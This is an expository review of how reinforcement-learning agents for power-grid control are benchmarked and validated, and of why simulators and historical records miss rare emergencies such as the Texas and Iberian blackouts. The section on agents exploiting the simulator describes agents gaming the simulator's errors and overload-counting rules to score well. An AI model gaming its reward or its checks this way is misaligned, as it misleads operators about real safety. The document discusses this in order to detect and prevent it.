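RTE launched a series of public competitions in 2019 to attract machine-learning researchers to grid control. The first ran for six weeks on a network with 14 substations. Entrants could change only the grid's connections, and the organisers scored them on ten secret scenarios. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the best results came from reinforcement learning, in which agents learned by trial and error in the simulator. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the network grew from 20 lines and 5 generators in 2019 to 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020.

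The best-documented competition was held with the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its two tracks. In the robustness track, an automated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, the agent faced shares of renewable energy that differed from those in its training data. Each agent ran through 24 separate weeks, two for each month of the year, with 2,016 steps per week and a 30-minute limit on computing time for the evaluation.

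Scores ran from −100 for an immediate blackout, through 0 for matching an agent that never acts, to 80 for completing the week. Agents could earn another 20 points by also cutting operating costs, but no team earned any of these. The results therefore show how well agents kept a strained grid running, but provide almost no evidence about cost savings.

The organisers' rule-based expert system scored about 25. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.3 for robustness and 51.1 for adaptability. The team narrowed more than 70,000 possible switching actions to 1,000, then trained a neural network to choose among them. In the final weeks, it gained about 10 points by supplementing standard gradient-based training with an evolutionary method, which varies the network's weights and keeps the versions that survive longest.

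Learning was not essential, though. An expert system that simulated 200 well-chosen actions in order came second in the adaptability track with a score of 49.3. All top ten teams in each track, including those with learned policies, tested candidate actions in the simulator before choosing one. On a real grid, that check would be only as accurate as the operator's model of the grid.

The opponent made a large difference to scores. An earlier Baidu agent, trained for a competition without surprise disconnections, scored 58.2 without them and 19.1 with the opponent active. The 2020 winner, which had trained against the opponent, scored 71.2 and 61.1 on the same tests. The switching agent in the line A example has the earlier agent's weakness, since it does well only until line A fails.

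Marot and colleagues also found that one team scored 10 points lower on the hidden test scenarios than on the validation scenarios, which it had used for repeated tuning. The other leading teams scored similarly on both sets and stayed in the same order. In nine of the 24 robustness weeks, nearly all in winter, no agent reached the end. The organisers judged some of those weeks close to impossible with the available actions, so an agent's survival rate depends partly on how many such weeks a test contains.

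In one winter week, after the opponent cut a major line at 6 a.m., Baidu's winning agent made 20 changes in four hours, some in sequences of three to five combined actions that Marot and colleagues considered beyond what human operators can plan. It then failed after another disconnection, one "that a human could most probably have solved". An average survival score would not show either the agent's ability to plan such sequences or the kind of problem it failed to solve.

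Progress on the larger networks was slow. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reports that even the best agents failed more than 30% of the competitions' test scenarios. The original 14-substation network is now close to solved. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) reports an agent that survived 98.4% of a four-week episode on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. The agent searches ahead through possible sequences of actions, as game-playing programs do. The agent's result averages the peaks of four training runs, so it slightly overstates performance.

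The best version of that agent trained on a yes-or-no reward for survival and peaked at 7,937 of 8,064 steps, compared with 4,484 for a reward that combined several objectives. Training for survival alone is effective on this benchmark, but it doesn't reward the agent for saving money or keeping more spare capacity than survival requires.

### Newer benchmarks and a runtime shield

Real grids have several control zones, so Marchesini and colleagues divide each network among a team of agents. MARL2GRID-TR is the resulting benchmark, which they built with transmission operators. They test one agent that sees the whole grid against a team trained with a related method, and measure survival on two years of test data:

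| Controller | Switching, 14 substations | Redispatch and curtailment, 118 substations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Simple rule that reconnects lines | not reported | 34% |
| Single agent | 38% | 67% |
| Team of agents | 79% | 58% |

The team did better than the single agent at switching on the small network but worse at redispatch on the large one, so neither result can be used to predict the other. Some other learned agents did worse than taking no action. The best switching method failed on the 118-substation network, where a single substation can have tens of thousands of layouts. When Marchesini and colleagues added explicit limits on overloads to the team's training, survival on the small network fell to 4%.

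Survival percentages are hard to compare between papers. A do-nothing agent survives 18% of an episode here but 10.5% in the tests by Zetto and colleagues because the set-ups differ, even though both use a 14-substation network. A score is only informative alongside the scores of a do-nothing agent and a competent rule-based controller on the same scenarios.

PowerZooJax covers more kinds of decision, from market bidding to running a data centre's own power supply, and is much faster because both simulation and training run on a graphics processor. Training on its transmission task for 20 million half-hour steps, or more than 1,100 simulated years, took 515 seconds, compared with about three hours for the CPU-based versions. However, all those years draw on the same demand profiles, so the extra speed gives the agent more practice without adding new kinds of day.

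In the transmission task, an agent decides which of 54 generators to run and at what output. Pan and colleagues compare it with a simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits:

| Controller | Cost per day | Rate of line overloads | Rate of reserve shortfalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | not stated | not stated |
| Agent trained on cost alone | £1.58 million | 36% | 7% |
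| Agent trained with penalties for breaches | £3.50 million | 6% | 0% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | not stated | not stated |

The agent trained on cost appears to save 45% compared with the simple rule, but it often overloads lines. The safer agent costs 21% more than the rule and still overloads lines. Neither comparison measures what the agent would save against a real operator, whose incumbent software minimises cost while keeping lines within their limits. Pan and colleagues also provide stressed test conditions, and say that strong results on their benchmark do not guarantee that an agent would operate a real grid safely.

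Another way to prevent breaches is to check each action before it takes effect. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, does this with a "shield" that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and leaves the grid as it is. After a forced line outage on the 14-substation network, an ordinary learned agent lasted an average of 50 steps out of a possible 200. With the shield it lasted 158, but the shield intervened about 24 times per episode and peak loading still averaged 114% of the limit. Because the shield can only block actions, it cannot relieve an overloaded line unless the agent proposes a remedy.

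A two-level agent, whose upper level chooses from a short list of safe switching actions, completed all 200 steps with the shield, and its peak loading was 85%. On a larger network, every version completed all 200 steps, and peak loading was almost the same for the ordinary agent without a shield (88%) as for the full system (87%). Two hundred steps is less than 17 hours, which is too short to distinguish good controllers from poor ones on that network.

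The shield also predicts each action's effect with the same model that then determines it, an advantage it would lose on a real grid. Malik acknowledges that a real deployment would need a fast and reliable substitute for that model. A fairer simulation would give the shield a slightly inaccurate model of the grid, with old measurements and some incorrect line parameters.

### Errors in the model

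Line parameters are one source of error. Power divides between parallel routes in inverse proportion to their reactance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current. In the example, the model predicts that after switching, line A and the other lines will have equal reactance and carry 450 MW each. Suppose that line A's true reactance is 20% lower than in the model, and that of the other route is 20% higher. Line A's share is then

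(1/0.8) / (1/0.8 + 1/1.2) = 60%

It would carry 540 MW, exactly the overload that the switching was meant to cure.

Some tasks are less sensitive to errors in the simulator. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, tested agents that adjust equipment to keep voltages between 95% and 105% of normal. They trained agents on an accurate version of a 200-node network and on three versions with errors in line impedance (resistance and reactance combined): 8% in a single line, 20% in a single line, and random errors of up to 20% in every line. They then tested each agent on the accurate network, and all of them usually corrected the voltages in a single adjustment.

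The errors did affect energy losses when the team also trained the agents to reduce those losses. This makes sense because any voltage within a band ten percentage points wide counts as a success, while every small misjudgement adds to the losses. An agent can therefore keep voltages within limits despite a bad model and still save less energy than predicted.

Shi and colleagues also changed the network's layout. They trained an agent on 20 selected outages of one or two lines, using a simplified version of the New England operator's own grid model with about 1,200 nodes. They then tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 scenarios, and it corrected the voltages in one adjustment every time. This is encouraging evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar layouts. But in the 20-outage test, losing the line sometimes removed the voltage problem before the agent acted, so some of those successes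 were not due to the agent. The "real-world" tests were also simulations. They show what happens when the parameters or connections change but the equations stay correct.

The equations themselves may be simplified. For a line with negligible resistance, the active power from node i to node j is

P_ij = V_i V_j sin(θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij

where V is voltage relative to normal, θ is its phase angle and x is the line's reactance. The common "DC" approximation sets every voltage to 1 and replaces the sine with the angle itself:

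P_ij = (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij

A DC model is much faster to solve, but it leaves out voltage and reactive power. After redispatch, it would put line A at 480 MW, 96% of its limit. Suppose the line also carries 200 MVAr of reactive power. The combined load is √(480² + 200²) = 520 MVA, and if the voltage has dropped to 95% of normal, the line carries as much current as 547 MVA would at normal voltage. If the 500 limit assumes normal voltage, the line is 9% over it, but the DC model would show it within the limit.

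*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) uses a DC version of a Grid2Op network without busbars, and warns that this does not reconstruct the full alternating-current grid. *AutoB2G*, a 2026 benchmark for controlling buildings that interact with the grid, includes a checklist for whether results hold under the full equations and outside the training conditions. Its own study meets the first condition but not the second. Faster solvers may reduce the need for the DC approximation. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes a neural network whose solutions violated power conservation about three times less than DC solutions did, even with up to 20 components out of service. The network does not yet work reliably on grids it was not trained on.

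Other errors come from what the simulator leaves out. Grid2Op is designed to model actions that a human could take, roughly minute by minute, rather than fast automatic control. Marchesini and colleagues list several omissions from their benchmark, including fast transients, the detailed behaviour of inverters and protection, and an explicit N-1 check. An agent could therefore complete a simulated month perfectly with switching actions that would trip a real relay within milliseconds.

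### Agents that exploit the simulator

Random errors are more of a problem when they differ between actions, because an agent selects the actions that score best, and an action can score well because it is good or because the simulator underestimates its cost. Suppose that 1,000 actions all truly cost the same and the simulator's error for each has a standard deviation of €100 an hour. If the errors are independent, the cheapest-looking action will appear to save about €320 an hour when it actually saves nothing. Training makes this worse because the agent returns to the same favourable error millions of times.

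An agent can also exploit the simulator's rules. Grid2Op counts the consecutive steps for which a line is overloaded and resets the count to zero when the line returns within its limit. Under the three-step rule, an agent could overload a line moderately for 15 minutes, relieve it for five, and repeat this all day without losing the line. A real conductor would still be hot when the next overload began. A survival reward doesn't discourage this, but a penalty for overloads would.

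Testers can check whether the agent is exploiting errors in its simulator by running it in a second one that different people built with different software. A saving that disappears there probably came from an error in the original. They can also inspect the agent's most profitable actions by hand, especially any that hold a line or a temperature just inside a limit. Randomising the simulator's parameters during training helps too, because an error that changes from one episode to the next is harder to exploit. None of this catches a fault that both simulators share, such as the same wrong entry in the operator's database.

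### Calibration, and savings smaller than the error

Engineers calibrate the simulator to reduce model errors. They feed it the recorded inputs and the incumbent's recorded actions, then compare the calculated flows or temperatures with the measured ones. They adjust uncertain parameters, such as a line's reactance or a chiller's efficiency, to narrow the gap, and repeat the comparison on a later period not used for fitting. A model kept matched to a particular plant in this way, often with live measurements, is called a digital twin. Pan and colleagues plan to build such twins with power companies' own grid models and operating data.

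Even if a simulator calibrated on the incumbent's data closely matches the records, that match doesn't show how accurately it predicts the effects of actions the incumbent never took. Luo and colleagues met this problem in their cooling project. Engineers can check some of those predictions with small planned experiments, such as raising a water setpoint by one degree for two hours and comparing the change in power use with the simulator's prediction.

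The remaining error matters most when the expected saving is small. Suppose the incumbent actually costs €100,000 a day and the agent €90,000. If the simulator overstates both by 15%, they appear to cost €115,000 and €103,500, and the saving is still 10%. But if engineers calibrated the simulator on the incumbent's data, it may be accurate for the incumbent and wrong for the agent. If it overstates only the agent's cost by 15%, the agent appears to cost €3,500 a day more than the incumbent. If it understates only the agent's cost by 15%, the saving appears to be 23.5%.

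The important quantity is therefore how far the two errors move together. If each has a standard deviation σ, as a percentage of cost, and their correlation is r, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of approximately

σ √(2(1 − r))

With σ at 15%, this is 21 percentage points when the errors are unrelated and 6.7 when their correlation is 0.9. A true saving of 10% would be hard to tell from zero in either case. The correlation is highest when the agent behaves much like the incumbent, and falls as the agent moves into conditions missing from the calibration data. When the agent's real costs are compared with the incumbent's simulated costs, most of the simulator's error no longer cancels, which can inflate the estimated saving.

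Errors of this size are common. The Amazon warehouse simulation was off by nearly as much, even for weekly totals. Simulating more days does not reduce the error, because the same wrong parameter affects every day. A narrow confidence interval from 10,000 simulated days reflects only the variation between days. Testers get a more realistic range by repeating the whole comparison with many plausible sets of parameters, and the saving is credible only if it appears with nearly all of them.

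### Putting real equipment in the loop

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulated plant with real equipment. In power hardware-in-the-loop testing, a computer simulates the grid in real time and calculates the voltage at the point where a device would connect. An amplifier applies that voltage to a real device, such as a battery's inverter, which converts direct current to alternating current. Sensors measure the resulting current, and the computer uses it in its next calculation. The device behaves as it would on a live grid, but a mistake affects only the laboratory.

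Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a project to build an AI controller that coordinates inverters, batteries and solar equipment to hold voltage steady on local grids. The team tested the controller in simulation, then connected it to commercial inverters and other devices in the laboratory while a real-time simulator produced rapid changes and disturbances.

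Rachid Darbali-Zamora, an engineer on the project, said that simulations capture a grid's dynamics but largely miss communication problems. With real devices, the team could check whether the controller still performed well when messages arrived late or data links slowed down.

A small delay can turn a good controller into a harmful one. Suppose a disturbance raises the voltage by 5%, and each second the controller makes a correction equal to the error it measures. With current measurements, the error is gone after one second. With measurements that are one second old, the error in successive seconds is +5, +5, 0, −5, −5, 0, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. In a simulator that delivers every message instantly, this controller would appear to work perfectly. Engineers can add delays to a simulator, but they first have to know how long the delays are and when they happen, which they can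 measure in tests with real equipment.

Real devices also round off commands, reject some of them, and run internal software that the manufacturer may not disclose. Hardware tests can expose these problems before a pilot, along with simple mistakes such as a reversed sign or a wrong unit. However, they cover much less than software simulation does. A simulated day takes a full day because the test has to run at the speed of the real equipment, and a laboratory can hold only a few devices. The rest of the grid is still a model with the errors described above. For the line A agent, a laboratory could include the substation's control computer and protection relays, but the 900 MW flowing south would have to be simulated.

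Sandia's team then moved to a wind-energy test facility and a university microgrid (a small local grid) that includes a data centre, both in Lubbock, Texas. They measured the controller's effect at a field site where voltage usually runs about 5% above normal, running the controller for one whole day and leaving it off for another. Sandia reports that voltage was visibly closer to its target with the controller on, but the published account gives no figure for the improvement. Comparing one day with another also cannot separate the controller's effect from a change in weather or demand.

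## Why historical data say little about rare grid emergencies

Replay and simulation both start from records made while the incumbent was in control, and nearly all of a grid's records come from ordinary days. Records of summer evenings help testers predict the next summer evening much more than they help predict a night when half the power stations freeze. On such a night, the agent receives readings it has never encountered, its actions have different effects, and the people and machines around it behave differently.

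### Three ways an emergency departs from the record

In the replay model of Sinclair and colleagues, a plant's next state depends on its present state, the agent's action and the external inputs. Emergencies make it useful to add a term for what everyone and everything else on the grid does:

x_(t+1) = f(x_t, a_t, b_t, ξ_t)

Here b_t covers the actions of relays, generators' own controls, other operators and customers. These actors follow their own policies, written together as β(b_t | x_t). Distribution shift can then come from changes in the inputs ξ, the plant's response f, or the other actors' behaviour β.

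Unusual inputs are the easiest to test. If a heat wave raises the city's demand from 900 MW to 1,200 MW, and 60% still flows through line A, the line carries 720 MW. A tester can find this by entering the higher demand into the simulator.

The same action has a different effect when the grid's behaviour changes. On an ordinary day, redispatching 100 MW reduces the flow on line A from 540 MW to 480 MW, below its limit of 500 MW. If a storm has disconnected another line and line A now takes 75% of the flow, it starts at 675 MW, and the same redispatch leaves it at 600 MW, far above the limit. A simulator with the correct grid layout would calculate this overload, but a model fitted to ordinary days could easily miss it.

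The behaviour of other actors is the hardest to learn from records. The station near the city might fail to start in the cold, or a relay might disconnect line A at 480 MW because a technician entered the wrong setting. A relay that acts only under extreme loads does nothing for years, so its blank record looks the same whether it is set correctly, set incorrectly or broken.

These changes tend to occur together because each helps to cause the next. Extreme weather both raises demand and damages equipment. The damage changes how power divides among the remaining lines and pushes flows and voltages towards the limits at which protection devices disconnect equipment. Each disconnection changes the grid again, while operators depart from their routines by cancelling maintenance and cutting off customers. A test that varies one factor at a time misses these interactions.

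The robustness test by Tjhay and colleagues covers a small part of this. One program sets random measurements to zero or multiplies them by a random factor, and each fault lasts 30 minutes on average. Two other programs imitate attackers, mostly by shifting readings by up to 10%, which earlier research found too small for an operator's error checks to catch. All three change only the agent's measurements, not the grid itself. An agent that passes can cope with bad sensor data, but it may still fail when the lines or relays behave differently.

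### What a quiet record can rule out

Suppose a type of emergency occurs once in 20 years on average, at a constant rate and independently of earlier ones. The probability that ten years of records contain none is e^(−10/20), or about 61%. An operator would need about 46 years of records for a 90% chance of having at least one example, and the oldest of those records would describe a grid with different power stations, lines and customers.

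The same arithmetic limits live trials. If an agent fails on any given day with probability p, and the days are independent, it gets through 90 days without a failure with probability (1 − p)^90. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.3%. Ninety clean days therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only daily failure rates above 3.3%, and a rate just below that would mean 12 failures a year. More generally, since e^(−3) is about 5%, the upper bound after a time T without failure is roughly 3/T:

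| Time without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 90 days | 12 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 10 years | 1 every 3.3 years |
| 30 years | 1 a decade |
| 60 years | 1 every 20 years |

Showing that an agent fails no more than once a decade takes about 30 years if it never fails in that time, or about 47 years if it fails once.

Assuming that days are independent overstates the evidence from a pilot, because dangerous weather comes in spells. If a typical spell lasts ten days, a 90-day pilot amounts to nine trials instead of 90. Nine spells without a failure rule out only failure rates above 28% per spell. A pilot that runs from May to July includes no winter storms, so its success is no evidence that the agent can handle them. The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same, but a developer who retrains it every year would never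 have a version with 30 years of service.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, examined this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their main concern was systems such as aircraft flight controls, with a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate, and the system then runs for a time t without failing, the probability that it survives a further time s is

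t / (t + s)

After one year without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another. To be 95% confident that it will run for the next ten years without failure, the assessor would need 190 failure-free years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing can't support a claim about a period far longer than the test unless the assessor already had strong reasons to believe it. They also considered good development practice, the record of similar products and backup versions built by separate teams, and found that none of these could make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

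One failure in 20 years is one in about 175,000 hours, far less demanding than the aircraft target. But the formula also assumes that test conditions match those in later service. They don't match in an emergency, so even 190 quiet years would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### The sizes of blackouts

Rarity would matter less if the largest blackouts were only a little worse than the ones on record. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and their colleagues studied North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found that their sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are much more common than a bell curve or an exponential distribution would predict. Over a wide range, the probability that a blackout exceeds size s falls approximately as a power law:

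P(size > s) ∝ s^(−α)

Their estimates put α between about 0.3 and 1, depending on the data and on how they measured blackout size. If α is 1, blackouts above 3,000 MW are one-tenth as common as blackouts above 300 MW. Under an exponential distribution with an average of 300 MW, they would be about 1/8,000 as common.

A heavy tail also makes the worst event on record a poor guide to the size of the next record. Under a power law with α = 1, a blackout that breaks the record has a one-in-four chance of being more than four times as large as the old record. If α is 0.3, the chance is about two in three. Under an exponential distribution, if the old record was five times the average, the chance is about one in three million. The power law can't hold for all sizes, since a blackout can't exceed the grid's total demand. Estimates of α also rest on few very large events.

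Testers should weigh an agent's small savings against any blackout risk it adds. An agent that saves €2,000 a day saves €730,000 a year. If it also raises the yearly probability of a €1 billion blackout by one in 1,000, an increase too small for any pilot to detect, the added expected loss is €1 million a year, which exceeds the savings.

Frequent minor failures may be a poor proxy for rare major ones. In simulations by Carreras, Dobson, Newman and colleagues, engineers strengthen the grid after blackouts while growing demand pushes it back towards its limits, and some measures that prevent small blackouts make large ones more likely. An agent could therefore reduce the number of overloads on a grid and still raise the risk of a regional collapse.

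### Solar plants near Odessa

Investigations of three recent grid events show what historical data can lack. No AI agent caused any of these events, so they are evidence about gaps in the data rather than about how agents behave.

The mildest began on 9 May 2021, when a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated the event with its regional body, Texas RE (*Odessa Disturbance*, 2021). A circuit breaker cleared the fault within a twentieth of a second, and the voltage recovered almost at once. The station lost 192 MW, but solar plants up to 200 miles away also cut their output by a total of 1,112 MW, and wind plants lost another 36 MW. The total loss was 1,340 MW, seven times the loss at the site of the fault.

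The fault was routine. The solar plants' own inverters and protection systems reduced the output; the fault did not physically cut off any of the plants. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had already studied faults of this type in its planning and operating models, but none of those studies had shown the loss of solar power.

One reason is that the usual simulations calculate in quarter-cycle steps and simplify an inverter's fast controls, which can react to shorter spikes. NERC and Texas RE list nine causes of solar disconnections in this event and earlier ones. The usual simulations can accurately represent only one of them, while electromagnetic transient simulations, which follow the electrical waveform, can represent eight. ERCOT had these more detailed models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants, but the models also appeared to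 lack the protection logic that manufacturers had built into the inverters.

An agent validated on ERCOT's models from before May 2021 would therefore have trained on a grid whose solar plants stayed connected through such faults. If its N-1 check treated this fault as the loss of a generating unit, it would have prepared for a loss of 192 MW.

NERC had published four reports on similar disturbances in California between 2016 and 2020. But most solar plant owners did not know that their equipment behaved this way until an outside body investigated.

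Adding the 2021 event to the test data would not have been enough either, because an agent tuned to survive a repeat of it would have faced a disturbance almost twice as large the next year. In June 2022, another fault near Odessa led to the loss of 2,555 MW, including 1,711 MW of solar output, according to NERC's report on that event. That total was close to the largest sudden loss that planners require the Texas grid to withstand.

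### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

A high-voltage line that carries little active power produces reactive power, which raises the voltage unless other equipment absorbs it. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their active output, whatever the voltage. A plant that generated 100 MW and absorbed 20 MVAr would absorb only 10 MVAr when its output halved. A sudden drop in solar output could therefore raise the voltage just when the grid needed more absorption. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less than the rules required.

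Spain's operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they switched them by hand. They had connected about 58% of the reactors' capacity by 12:32 and did not have time to connect the rest. Earlier in the day, power and voltage had oscillated across the grid, and operators had responded with measures that the French and Spanish operators had agreed in advance. ENTSO-E found that these measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage by reducing the load on the lines.

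Starting at 12:32:57, three groups of generator disconnections then removed 2,010 MW in 20 seconds. Each loss raised the voltage further and led to more disconnections. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. The sequence took 24 seconds, so it would fit inside one five-minute step of Grid2Op. An agent that acts once per step could have helped only by leaving the grid in a safer state earlier in the morning.

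Automatic load shedding did not change the outcome in Spain. When a grid has too little generation, cutting off customers restores the balance and stops the fall in frequency. In Spain, it also took load off lines that were already too lightly loaded. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such schemes can sometimes make overvoltage worse. An agent trained on earlier generation shortages would have learned that load shedding helps, but in this case it could do harm.

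Power Magazine calls the morning "unremarkable", and a check for unusual weather or demand might have raised no alarm. The danger lay in the state of the grid. EPRI found that the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025 up to that day. Operators also carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning.

Investigators disagree somewhat about how surprising the event was. ENTSO-E emphasises that it was the first of its kind. In a set of slides on the blackout, Bialek (2026) writes that the rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected", and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, says the conditions were "challenging but should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". EPRI reports that voltages in Spain had repeatedly exceeded their limits and that generators had often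 disconnected as a result. (Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, and they have an interest in where the blame falls.)

The historical records contained many days with high voltage, none of which ended in a collapse. An agent trained on those data to cut costs could have learned that running few power stations that control voltage is cheap and safe. A simulator in which every generator holds its assigned voltage would have supported the same conclusion.

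The combination of causes would also have been hard to find by testing one hazard at a time. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generator disconnections among the factors that interacted. UKERC quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe. Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, but a stress test built around low inertia would not have prepared an agent for this blackout.

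The historical record now includes the Iberian blackout, but with gaps. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel did not yet know why two of the early disconnections had happened. The voltage reading for one of them, 435.4 kilovolts, might already have included the effect of the lost generation, so it is hard to tell whether high voltage caused the disconnection or resulted from it. The panel also had to estimate the loss of very small solar installations.

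Bialek notes that Spain's grid operator has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage, which should make a repeat less likely. Data from before the change therefore come from plants that responded differently from those an agent would work with now. Overvoltage blackouts are also no longer unique to Iberia. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a second ENTSO-E panel found that overvoltage caused one in North Macedonia.

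### The Texas emergency of February 2021

The Texas cold wave brought unusual inputs and changed how plants and other actors behaved, all at once. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by NERC and FERC, the US federal energy regulator, found that 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states had a total of 4,124 outages, output reductions and failed starts. In ERCOT's area, an average of 34,000 MW, almost half of the grid's record winter demand at the time, was unavailable for more than two days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died.

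Temperatures in places were 40 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit below the normal daily minimum. Yet 81% of the outages due to freezing happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit, so a simulator that relied on those limits would have shown those units still running. Gas wells and processing plants froze or lost power, which left some power stations without fuel. FERC and NERC also found that load shedding had cut electricity to gas facilities that supplied power stations, so disconnecting customers balanced the grid at that moment but could reduce generation later. A simulator that modeled only the electricity grid would have shown the immediate benefit but not the later risk.

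The emergency was the fourth cold-weather event in ten years to threaten the region's grid, and forecasters had warned of the cold about a week ahead. But unplanned outages grew to 65,622 MW, compared with 14,702 MW in the largest earlier event, in 2011. An agent validated on the previous decade might have handled every cold spell in the data without facing outages more than about a quarter as large. Although generation outages are not the same quantity as blackout size, a heavy tail makes this kind of jump over the old record likely.

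Records of ordinary outages make failures look independent, which hides the risk of many power stations failing at once. Suppose a grid has 100 stations, and each is out of service 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. The probability that 30 or more are out at once is less than one in a million billion. Now suppose one day in 1,000 is cold enough to raise every station's outage probability to 40%. On that day, the probability that 30 or more are out is about 98%. Yet the average outage rate rises only from 5% to 5.04%, which is too small a change for a tester to notice in the data.

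The operators also had very little time to act. At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding, then another 1,000 MW. Power stations kept failing and the grid's frequency kept falling, until the operators had nine minutes to prevent automatic protection from disconnecting a further 17,000 MW of generation. Losing that generation could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. The operators kept cutting demand, and the frequency recovered. Load shedding later peaked at 20,000 MW.

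An agent that acts every five minutes would have made one or two decisions in those nine minutes. If it had trained in Grid2Op, where any unmet demand ends the episode, it would never have learned which or how many customers to disconnect when nothing else works.

### Comparing the agent's risk with the incumbent's

Supporters of control agents can fairly reply that people and conventional automation were in charge during all three events. UKERC quotes the power engineer Keith Bell's estimate that the world sees one or two major power outages a year. If there were 100 comparable grids, each would have one every 50 to 100 years on average. A rule that controllers must prove themselves in unprecedented emergencies before running a grid would disqualify the incumbents too. On this view, an agent should be judged on its risk of severe failure relative to the incumbent's.

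The comparison could favour the agent in some respects. Spain's operators were connecting reactors by hand, and EPRI recommends more automation of voltage control. It also notes that rapid switching can outpace the analysis tools control rooms typically use, which may update only every five or ten minutes. Software that checked the effect of each switching action on voltage could plausibly have done better.

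Relative risk is the fairer standard, but it is even harder to measure. Suppose the incumbent suffers a blackout once in 20 years, and four out of five of those blackouts begin in equipment that neither the incumbent nor the agent controls, so they would happen under either. If the agent doubles the rate of the remaining fifth, the total rate rises by 20%, to one blackout in about 17 years. Testers would need about 3,300 years of operation, added up across grids, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

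The incumbent also has a long history of failures that engineers have investigated. After a blackout they change relay settings, operating rules and training, and other operators can read the report. They have no such history for a new agent, so even if the agent and the incumbent had the same estimated risk, the agent's estimate would be much less certain. A simple count of blackouts would also leave out the incumbent's rescues, such as the one in Texas.

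Testers can make some progress by putting both controllers through the same reconstructed emergencies, with real operators making the incumbent's decisions. Simulator errors that affect both sides partly cancel in the comparison, but that doesn't help with an error like the one at Odessa. If the simulated solar plants never disconnect, testers can't learn how either controller would respond when real plants do. Any one grid also has only a handful of past emergencies to reconstruct, so testers have to design most of the cases themselves.

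## Stress tests for conditions missing from the record

The simplest way to design an emergency is to take a recorded day and make its conditions more severe. In the line A example, a tester could raise the city's demand in small steps and note the level at which each remedy stops working. Line A has a limit of 500 MW and normally carries 60% of the flow, so it stays within its limit without any remedy until demand passes 833 MW. Redispatching 100 MW raises that threshold to 933 MW. Switching alone, which cuts line A's share to 50%, raises it to 1,000 MW, and both remedies together raise it to 1,100 MW.

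The sweep also shows which tests are worth running. Below 833 MW every controller passes, and above 1,100 MW none can pass with these actions. An agent that combines the remedies does better than one that always picks the best single remedy only between 1,000 and 1,100 MW. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving cars, similarly reports that practitioners valued a method that computes the hardest scenarios a car could still handle, because differences in performance are clearest near the safety limit.

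Hazards that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a heat wave raises demand by 10% and also cuts line A's limit by 10%, from 500 MW to 450 MW, because hot lines can carry less. After switching, the line would carry 450 MW at normal demand and 495 MW at the higher demand. Either change alone would leave the line at or below its limit, but both together would overload it by 10%.

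Pan and colleagues apply such changes one at a time in PowerZooJax. In the transmission task, the share of cases with overloaded lines rose for both of their learned agents:

| Test condition | Agent trained on cost alone | Agent trained with penalties for breaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test days | 36% | 6% |
| Demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |
| Line limits cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |

The penalised agent was still safer and never ran short of reserves, but its overload rate almost tripled when the limits fell. In the market-bidding task, Pan and colleagues raised demand by 10% or cut wind output by 5%, and neither change altered the ranking of the bidding strategies. A 5% cut is mild, since a calm week can remove most of a region's wind power.

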